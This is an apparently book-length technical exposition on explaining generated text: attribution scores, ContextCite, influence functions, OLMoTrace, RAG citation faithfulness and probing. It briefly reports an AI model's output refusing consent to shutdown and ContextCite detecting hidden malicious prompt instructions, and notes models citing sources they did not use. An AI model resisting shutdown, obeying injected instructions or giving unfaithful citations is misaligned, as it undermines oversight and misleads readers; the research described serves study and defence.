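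Reading 128 texts from a neural generator gives much weaker assurance. A network given the restaurant's name might describe The Eagle correctly but not The Wrestlers. Some contestants avoided this by replacing names with placeholders in the input, which made the network's behaviour more uniform and so easier to check.

Otherwise, the tester has to rely on sampling. Suppose someone reads 630 texts, the number of inputs in the restaurant test, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{630}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ is above about 0.47%. So a perfect result is compatible with an error in about one text out of 210. For a guide that publishes 100,000 descriptions, that would be more than 470 mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are typical of those the program will meet, and unusual inputs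 often cause trouble.

Reiter writes in his blog post *Challenges are Same for Neural and Rule NLG* that ensuring good text in unusual cases is also one of the biggest problems for people who build rule-based products. He criticizes academic research on neural generators for usually measuring average performance, when a company needs to know how bad the worst text could be. Readable rules let a tester work out which inputs are likely to cause trouble, although the tester can still miss one, as happened with the tied basketball match in Reiter's own template.

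### Keeping a program up to date

Van Miltenburg and Lin cite Reiter's book for the view that rule-based systems may be easier to maintain and to make small changes to. Reiter's blog post describes problems with both kinds of system. Customers want to change the wording or content of a text themselves, without learning programming or linguistics, but most people find it hard to edit the rules, and someone then has to check the result. A neural generator learns to imitate its training texts, which can become outdated when the world changes. Reiter's example is Covid rules, which changed often, so a program needed to stop imitating the old texts.

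Language models that follow written instructions have made it much easier to request a change. An editor can now add "do not mention the price" to a prompt without any programming, whereas with a rule-based system the same request might have gone to a developer. But the editor cannot tell in advance what else the instruction will change. The model might also stop mentioning that a restaurant is good value, and the editor would have to generate new texts and read them to find out.

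How much a publisher should give up for better prose depends on its readers. In Reiter's experience, once a text is readable enough, people care more about better information than better wording. RDFpyrealb's fluency score of 4.60 out of 7 might be acceptable to an engineer who reads the same kind of report every morning, but not to the publisher of a restaurant guide that has to attract readers.

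## Tracing generated words back to the prompt

The neural system that described Cotto as a coffee shop "with a low price range" had no price in its input. A developer who suspects that the words "coffee shop" caused the mistake can partly test this without retraining the network, by deleting those words from the input and checking whether "low price range" becomes less likely. Attribution methods do this more systematically by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

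### Removing parts of the prompt

The simplest method removes one part at a time. If $\ell_y(x)$ is the logit of token $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without part $i$, that part's score is

$$R_i=\ell_y(x)-\ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

For example, if "1810" has a logit of 5 when the prompt includes the birth-year fact and 1 when it doesn't, the fact's score is the difference, 4. Scoring $n$ parts of a prompt this way takes $n+1$ runs of the network, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room*.

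These scores can mislead when a prompt repeats information. Suppose a prompt gives Chopin's birth year in both a database fact and a short biography, and the year's logit is 5 with either or both of them and 1 with neither. Removing just one leaves the logit at 5, so both score zero, even though the model took the year from the prompt.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case better. They compare the output with and without a part for every possible selection of the other parts:

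$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all parts, and $f(S)$ is the logit when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average effect of adding it, over every possible order of adding the parts. In the example, the database fact raises the logit by 4 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. The biography's value is also 2, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 1 to 5.

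Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output (counting a fixed starting value), missing parts of the input get no credit, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes more. The proof doesn't specify what should replace a missing part, which Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, list as an open difficulty in applying Shapley values to language models.

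The other difficulty is the amount of computation. A prompt with $n$ parts has $2^n$ possible selections of those parts, so 20 facts require about a million runs of the network, and 98 sentences would require about $3\times10^{29}$. In practice, programs estimate the values from a sample of selections. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this by fitting a weighted linear model to the sampled results.

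### Gradients

Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's vector gives the rate at which the logit changes when the numbers in the vector change slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the gradients for every token in the prompt. A common score multiplies the gradient by the vector itself:

$$\nabla_{x_i}\ell_y(x)\cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ now stands for the vector of token $i$.

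Gradients are limited because they describe only the effect of tiny changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. The gradient can similarly be close to zero when a network already gives its answer a probability near 1.

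They proposed integrated gradients, which start from a neutral baseline $b$, such as a vector of zeros, and average the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}\ell_y\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. A program approximates the integral in steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were enough.

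They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to satisfy certain reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of requirements that do single the method out.

### Why this word and not another

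A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, so a single importance score for each input word combines the reasons for rejecting every alternative. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores usually put the most weight on the last word, "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing". But the important word for explaining why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" is "dog", and for "barking" over "walking" it is "stop".

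To get a contrastive score, they subtract the effect on the alternative token $z$ from the effect on the chosen token $y$:

$$C_i=\bigl[\ell_y(x)-\ell_y(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]-\bigl[\ell_z(x)-\ell_z(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

The contrastive score $C_i$ also accounts for the fact that logits matter only relative to one another. Under softmax, $\ell_y-\ell_z$ equals $\log(p(y)/p(z))$, so $C_i$ measures how much part $i$ changes the odds between the two tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the label "birth year" from the Chopin facts lowers the logits of both "1810" and "1811" by 3, while deleting the value "1810" lowers them by 4 and 0.5 respectively. The label then has a contrastive score of 0, since it helps explain why the model wrote a year but not why it wrote "1810" rather than "1811". The value has a score of 3.5.

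Yin and Neubig tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw texts with two easily confused candidate words and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Their accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% with no explanation to 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. With removal scores, it was 63.1% for the ordinary version and 64.6% for the contrastive one. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, the students guessed correctly 52% of the time even with contrastive explanations, little better than chance.

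The person asking also has to choose the alternative. That is easy if they know what the model should have written, but harder if they are checking a text for unknown mistakes.

### Whole sentences and passages

To explain a longer output, most methods score its probability as a whole, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$p(r_1,\ldots,r_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(r_t\mid x,r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1})$$

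The probability of each generated word depends on the prompt and on the words already written, so part of the prompt's influence can be indirect. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads someone's birth year and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the birth year from the prompt might hardly affect the probability of the second sentence, because the model can still get the year from the first. The paper's method does not follow such chains, so someone would have to trace the age to the first sentence and then that sentence to the prompt.

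ContextCite looks for the parts of a prompt that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score. The method works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose random sets of parts to remove, with each part having a 50% chance of staying.
3. For each shortened prompt, record the probability $p$ that the model gives to the original statement. The model does not write a new answer.
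4. Convert each probability to log odds, $g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit and therefore suit a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which parts stayed in, and use its weights as the scores.

The fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl(g_k-c-\sum_j w_j v_{kj}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

where $v_{kj}$ is 1 if part $j$ stayed in trial $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a constant. The last term penalises large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. This technique, called LASSO, suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

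Suppose the prompt contains Chopin's birth year, birthplace and instrument, and someone wants to explain "1810" after "Chopin was born in". Here are four trials, with invented probabilities:

| Birth year | Birthplace | Instrument | Probability of "1810" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Kept | 95% | 2.94 |
| Kept | Removed | Removed | 90% | 2.20 |
| Removed | Kept | Removed | 20% | −1.39 |
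| Removed | Removed | Kept | 10% | −2.20 |

These trials are balanced, so without the penalty, a fact's weight is just the average log odds with the fact minus the average without it. For the birth year, this is

$$\frac{2.94+2.20}{2}-\frac{-1.39-2.20}{2}\approx4.36$$

The birthplace gets 0.78 and the instrument −0.03. In a balanced set like this, the penalty moves every weight toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, the weights become 4.26 for the birth year, 0.68 for the birthplace and 0 for the instrument. The birth year is therefore mainly responsible for "1810", and the piano contributed nothing.

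A real model might well give "1810" a high probability in all four trials, because it learned Chopin's birth year in training. All the weights would then be close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that users may find this unintuitive, since the prompt contains a fact that supports the statement. But near-zero weights are correct if the model didn't rely on that fact.

Repetition can also produce low weights. Suppose five sentences each give the year and any one of them is enough. Each sentence then makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one trial out of 16, so its weight is about a sixteenth of their combined effect. Shapley values would give each sentence a fifth. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to be less reliable in such cases, and suggest checking it against a few trials that were not used to fit it. In the Chopin example, the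 linear model predicts a probability of about 95% (ignoring the penalty) when only the instrument is missing. If the true probability were 50%, nobody should trust the weights. Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition is the same kind of check.

### How well ContextCite and MExGen work

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers and summaries by two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of removing random sets of sentences. With only 32 trials per answer, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on gradients, attention weights, similarity in meaning, and removing one sentence at a time.

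In one illustration, 32 trials were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Explaining an answer this way still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, although the trials can run in parallel, and explaining further statements from the same answer takes little extra computation.

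ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a prompt as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. For Phi-3-mini, this test used only 20 handwritten attacks and 22 computer-generated ones. In one miss, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and the top-scoring sentence was about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that topic even without the hidden attack, so ContextCite had probably identified the real cause.

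ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, but many companies provide only the text their models write. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework called MExGen that can work without probabilities. It has the model answer each altered prompt and scores how similar the new answer is to the original. To avoid testing every word in a long document, MExGen scores whole sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those.

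MExGen can use several scoring methods. C-LIME fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but alters only a few parts of the prompt at a time. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values by considering only each part's neighbours. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these with removing one part at a time and with PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley-based program. They altered the highest-scoring parts first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. Higher numbers are better, but they are comparable only within a row:

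| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries (XSUM), DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries (XSUM), Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM), DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM), Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

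L-SHAP did better than C-LIME on one of the five tests and tied with it on another, although the paper describes C-LIME as consistently the best. The advantage over PartitionSHAP was large for DistilBart and small for the other two models. Removing one part at a time did nearly as well as C-LIME for DistilBart, so the more complicated methods are not always worth the extra computation.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, who thought that C-LIME explained the summaries more faithfully than L-SHAP did and preferred explanations based on the similarity of the texts to ones based on the model's probabilities. But the researchers acknowledge that participants were judging how faithful the explanations looked, so this is evidence about plausibility.

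Neither team tested its method against the other's. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied MExGen with L-SHAP to questions about short passages, using Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. These models are still far smaller than today's leading ones, which may depend on their prompts differently.

### The dispute over attention

Transformers compute attention weights, which look like attributions but do not necessarily explain the output. For example, if an attention head at "in" puts most of its weight on "1810" in the prompt, that alone does not establish why the model wrote "1810".

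Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention explains the predictions of older recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and had a single attention layer. They reasoned that if it did, attention should roughly agree with gradients and removal scores, and changing the attention weights should change the predictions. Neither was consistently true. The correlation between how attention and gradients ranked the words was about 0.44 for film reviews and −0.02 for one question-answering task, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but Jain and Wallace found very different weights, emphasising words such as "was", that produced practically the same prediction.

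Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to swapping the weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand for one review doesn't show that any trained network would behave that way. They also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. For sorting news articles, a network forced to attend equally to every word scored 0.960 out of 1 and one that had learned where to attend scored 0.964, so it is not surprising that changing the weights made little difference there.

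They then trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the original weights contained useful information, they put those weights into a simpler network that processed each word separately. On a task of detecting diabetes from medical notes, the simpler network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently.

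Together, the experiments suggest that attention weights contain information about which words are useful, but do not reliably identify the words responsible for a prediction. According to Bastings and Filippova, the weights are unreliable for this because they measure how much one step draws on the vector at each position, and by then that vector may already contain information from other words. They recommend gradients and removal for finding out which words mattered, because these methods cover the whole path from the input to the output.

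Most of these experiments sorted texts into categories, so their results may not apply to generation. ContextCite's tests do apply to generation, and they support the same caution. Attention scores came close to ContextCite's results for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, and a user would not have known in advance which model to trust them for.

### Altered inputs and conflicting scores

Removing part of a prompt can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training, which breaks the validity condition for testing an explanation. Bastings and Filippova point out that this affects both removal scores and any test that judges other methods by removing words. The problem therefore affects the evaluations of ContextCite and MExGen. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated the effects of altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so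 they argued from mathematical requirements instead. But their method, integrated gradients, does not avoid the problem, because the points between a zero vector and a real word's vector do not correspond to any word.

Removing whole sentences usually leaves more natural text than removing single words, but it can still change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. The Chopin facts avoid this problem because each one names its subject.

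Another option is to replace words instead of deleting them. MExGen can use a language model to fill the gaps, and C-LIME stays close to the original prompt by changing only a little at a time. Changing Chopin's birth year to 1825 also leaves an ordinary prompt. However, someone has to choose a suitable replacement for each part, unless the model was trained to handle gaps, as Madsen and colleagues' model was.

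Two attribution methods can disagree on the same input without either being wrong. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because the output equals it the whole way. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

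The choice should depend on how someone plans to use the scores. An editor who wants to know whether deleting a sentence from the prompt would change the generated text needs a removal score, and can check it by deleting the sentence. A gradient is a poor substitute because, as Madsen and colleagues write, attribution often measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of a change that matters to people.

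Bastings and Filippova add that a list of scores explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense. If "coffee shop" scored high for Cotto's "low price range", the developer would know which words to suspect. But the score would be the same whether the network had learned that coffee shops are cheap or was repeating a phrase that often followed those words in its training texts.

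## Tracing generated text back to training data and cited sources

The developer has to look at the network's training texts to find out why it linked "coffee shop" with low prices. People who ask where a generated sentence comes from may want to know which training texts caused it, where the same words already appear, or what source the system cites for it, and these can be three different documents.

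### Leaving a document out

The most direct way to test whether a biography of Chopin taught a model the year 1810 is to delete the biography, train the model again and see whether "1810" becomes less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from statistics to neural networks, estimate the result without retraining:

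$$f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of "1810", and $\theta$ is the list of the model's weights. The left side is the change in $f$ if the model had trained without passage $z$, one of $N$ passages. On the right:

- $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, which measures how strongly the passage pulls on each weight.
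- $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights move. Its inverse converts a pull into a movement. If the other passages hold a weight firmly in place, $z$ can't have moved it far.
- $\nabla f(\theta)$ measures how much the log probability of "1810" changes when the weights move.

Suppose a model has one weight and 100 training passages. If the biography's gradient is −3, the curvature is 2 and the gradient of $f$ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.5 × ½ × (−3) = −0.0075. Deleting the biography would make "1810" about 0.75% less likely.

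For a model with 52 billion weights, $H$ is a table of about $2.7\times10^{21}$ numbers, too large to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to a model of that size by approximating $H$. The largest network anyone had previously studied this way had 300 million weights. They considered only the MLP weights and treated the layers as independent. Within each layer, they made a further assumption that let them replace one large table with two much smaller ones. The formula also requires a gradient for every passage, so they searched samples of at least 10 million passages instead of all the training data.

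Grosse and colleagues found that no single passage mattered much. For the eight outputs whose scores they plotted, adding another copy of a passage would rarely have raised the output's log probability by more than 0.1, and never by as much as 1. They concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many passages together, and if "1810" is like them, it has no single source either.

The influential passages also changed with the size of the model. One output was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the output but had little to do with its subject. In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal is about to part from its crew. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before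 phrases related to the answer. For example, "Chopin was born in 1810" might teach a model to complete "Chopin was born in", while "1810 was the year of Chopin's birth" might not.

### Do the estimates match real retraining?

For a simple statistical model that classified handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. But the formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, and neural network training usually stops before that, if such a point exists at all. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that for neural networks the formula instead approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit a passage better or worse while keeping it close to its original state. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this effect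 because retraining would have taken too much computation. They acknowledge that they did not test how well it reflects what happens in training.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoided the approximation by working backward through every step of a training run, with its random choices fixed. They tested their method by deleting random sets of passages, each 1% of the data, and retraining. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Earlier methods, including the one Grosse and colleagues used, did no better than chance. However, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training, and this has to be repeated for each output.

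This success does not seem to extend to training a model from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and arithmetic and used MAGIC to score blocks of training text. Over stretches of 100 training steps, the scores' correlation with the results of retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. After the researchers fixed this, the correlation was about 0.2, which they could not distinguish from chance.

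Repeating the training with changes such as a different random seed produced almost unrelated rankings of individual blocks, with correlations of at most 0.09. A claim that a particular document taught the model a behavior may therefore hold for only one training run, even when others use the same data. Claims about whole categories of text held up better. When the worked examples were deleted from one stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of random text was deleted.

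Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, also got good results with large groups of passages. They trained small models on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then deleted the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences and retrained. This always lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median difference of 12 percentage points. High influence scores can evidently identify text that affects accuracy, even where a single document's score means little.

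### Learning a fact without reading it

If a model says Chopin was born in 1810, a person who asks for the source probably expects a document that gives his birth year, but influence functions often return passages that don't. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a version of influence functions efficient enough to search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-weight model's training data. BM25, a standard keyword search, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact after one extra step of training on them. Many of the passages TrackStar found only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question takes. Passages that stated a fact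 and passages that influenced the model overlapped more in larger models.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", and without many of the sentences that mentioned only one half. On a multiple-choice test, the first model got about 660 of the facts right, and the second got only 261 of those wrong. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the second model could probably also infer some answers from related facts or from how common each answer is.

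For the facts that did disappear, the removed sentences must have mattered, so a good method should rank them highly. In the best case, only 26% of the top ten passages for the Wikipedia model mentioned both halves of the fact. Most mentioned just one. The best result for a model trained on a different collection of texts was 35%. These models were much smaller than current ones, and the results of Chang and colleagues suggest that larger models may do better.

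### Finding the same words

OLMoTrace looks for training documents that contain the same words as the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. Given a response, the program:

1. finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing from one sentence into the next;
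2. keeps the most distinctive stretches, about 23 in an average response, by multiplying together how common each token is and choosing the lowest results;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch;
4. ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the prompt and response.

For the first step, OLMoTrace uses the same kind of alphabetical index as infini-gram. It looks up the text from each starting word to the end of the response. The index rarely contains that exact text, but the program can find where it would go in alphabetical order. The entry with the longest match from the starting word must be directly before or after that place, so the program needs only one lookup per starting word and can do them all at once. In tests on 98 conversations, it searched 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.46 seconds per response.

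A match helps a reader check a claim. When OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace displayed a web page with the same words, and the reader could open the page and judge how reliable it was. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output, or as a citation for it. When OLMo solved a competition problem, for example, one line of its calculation appeared word for word in its training data. The model could have memorised the line or worked it out, and the match doesn't show which. The same caution applies to the similar passages that Madsen and colleagues retrieve. In infini-gram, by contrast, the matching passages do cause the prediction.

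A document can also affect the output without matching it. A biography that reads "Born in 1810, Chopin..." might have taught the model the year, but it would not match "Chopin was born in 1810". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. Renaming the variables in a longer piece of code often stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because each new name interrupted the match.

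The matches may also be fragments. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model's biography of Celine Dion gives her date of birth and then her birthplace, which belong to separate matches. Every piece of that part of the biography appears somewhere in the training data, but no single document contains all of it verbatim.

### Citing a source and using it

Many chatbots and AI search engines retrieve documents, add them to the prompt and cite them in the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If such a system writes "Chopin was born in 1810" and cites an encyclopedia, the reader can check whether the encyclopedia gives the same year. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the citation correct if it does, and faithful only if the encyclopedia also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned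 Chopin's birth year in training could write "1810" from memory and then cite whichever document gave that year, so the citation would be correct but not faithful.

Most studies measure only whether a cited source supports the claim, and many citations fail even that test. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that between 40% and 68% of the citations from three AI search engines were accurate. Among "deep research" systems, which search at greater length and write reports, GPT-5 scored highest, at 79.1%. Newer systems may well do better. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a much smaller model and found that about 42% of its cited claims lacked support even in the best setting. The paper calls the share of supported claims "faithfulness", which readers can easily mistake for a measure of whether the model used the source.

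Wallat and colleagues tried to measure whether a model uses the documents it cites. They had Command R+, a model designed for answering with citations, answer questions from five retrieved documents. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a document for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked again. The phrase alone isn't evidence for anything, so a model that cites the altered document for it is probably just matching words. When the model repeated its original phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

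The 57% comes from documents that Wallat and colleagues had altered to attract a citation, so it is not an estimate for ordinary answers. Adding the phrase to a relevant document might also make the document support it. The researchers therefore read too much into the test when they describe the figure as the share of citations that the model added to fit an answer it already had. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), which reproduced the test, points out that the test lacked a control. Still, the results are good evidence that the model often chose citations by matching words, and a reader could not tell those citations from faithful ones.

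A more direct test is to change the year in the encyclopedia, as in the altered birth-year example. If the system still writes "1810" and cites the encyclopedia, the original citation was probably unfaithful. The methods for scoring parts of a prompt can automate such tests.

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Their citations cannot be faithful, because the model had not seen the sources when it wrote, but they may still be useful. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which human evaluators found hallucination rates of 41% when models cited sources as they wrote and 37% when they added the citations later. For a reader who only wants to check the year, whether the source supports the answer matters more than whether the model used it, but the model's use of the source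 matters more to a publisher who has corrected an error in its encyclopedia and wants to know whether the system's answers will change.

### What each method needs

Developers of the rule-based program can answer all these questions from the log for "1810", including who wrote the template and when, if they kept a history of their changes. Running the program again gives the same answer, unlike retraining a network with a new seed. The developers still need a separate record of where the year in the database came from.

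For neural text, what people can find out depends on what the developer makes available:

| Method | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | An estimate of which passages affected the output |
| MAGIC | The training data, code and settings, and enough computing power to repeat the training | A more accurate estimate, at least for fine-tuning |
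| OLMoTrace | All the training data, but not the weights | Where the same words occur |
| Checking a citation for support | The answer and the cited document | Whether the document agrees with the statement |
| Testing a citation for use | The ability to change the documents and run the model again | Whether the statement depended on the document |
| Rule-based log | The rules, the database and their history | Which fact and template produced the words, and who wrote them |

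Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so only they can use the first three methods on those models. Outsiders can check whether a cited page supports a statement. They can also test whether the model used a document if they supply the documents themselves, but they usually can't do this in a search product that chooses its own. If a model with unpublished training data writes "1810" without a citation, a reader can confirm the year in an encyclopedia but cannot find out which texts the model learned it from.

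## Reading the computation inside the network

Deleting Chopin's birth year from the prompt or the training data can help establish where a network got "1810", but not how it computed its output from that source. Anyone who has the weights can record the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Working out what these numbers represent is harder, because superposition can spread one feature over many of them.

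### Decoding a single layer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. Suppose they want to know whether a layer represents the fact that a text states someone's birth year. They run the network on thousands of texts, save the vector $h$ at a chosen position, and label each vector "yes" or "no". The probe learns a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ that turn a vector into a probability:

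$$p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

If the probe is accurate on new texts, simple arithmetic can extract the information from that layer. But the network may not use that information, as Madsen and colleagues point out.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), tested both possibilities on rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line ending in a word like "fright", and the models wrote a second line ending in a word like "night". Probes could predict the second rhyme word from the vector at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The probes worked on three families of models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), and worked better on larger models.

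Ma and Rui then replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, a test called activation patching. Of more than ten models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. A vector that merely represented the sound of "fright" would help a probe guess "night", so the probes' success is weak evidence of a plan. But the failed patches don't prove that the other models had no plan, because the information could be spread over several positions.

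The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and computes the scores as if that vector were the final one:

$$\ell_y^{(k)}=h_k\cdot W_y$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector after layer $k$, and $W_y$ is the learned vector for token $y$. The result is a ranking of possible next words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this ranking is possible because $h_k$ is a partial sum of the final vector.

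In the earlier example with a vocabulary of four tokens, the final vector was (2, 1). Suppose the vector halfway through the network was (0, 2), so the later layers added (2, −1). Using the same invented values of $W_y$:

| Token | Score halfway | Added by later layers | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| Poland | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Warsaw | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| a | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Halfway through the network, "Poland" has the highest score, and the later layers raise "1810" above it. A researcher can check which of those layers mattered by removing one layer's contribution at a time and running the rest of the network. The halfway scores are harder to interpret than the final ones, because an intermediate vector may not be in the form that the output step uses. Tuned versions of the lens learn a correction for each layer, but they can still only express what a vector represents as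 a list of tokens.

### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder has a vocabulary of its own, which it learns from the activations. It takes a vector from one layer and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that is supposed to correspond to one feature, and $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the $z_j$ are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss:

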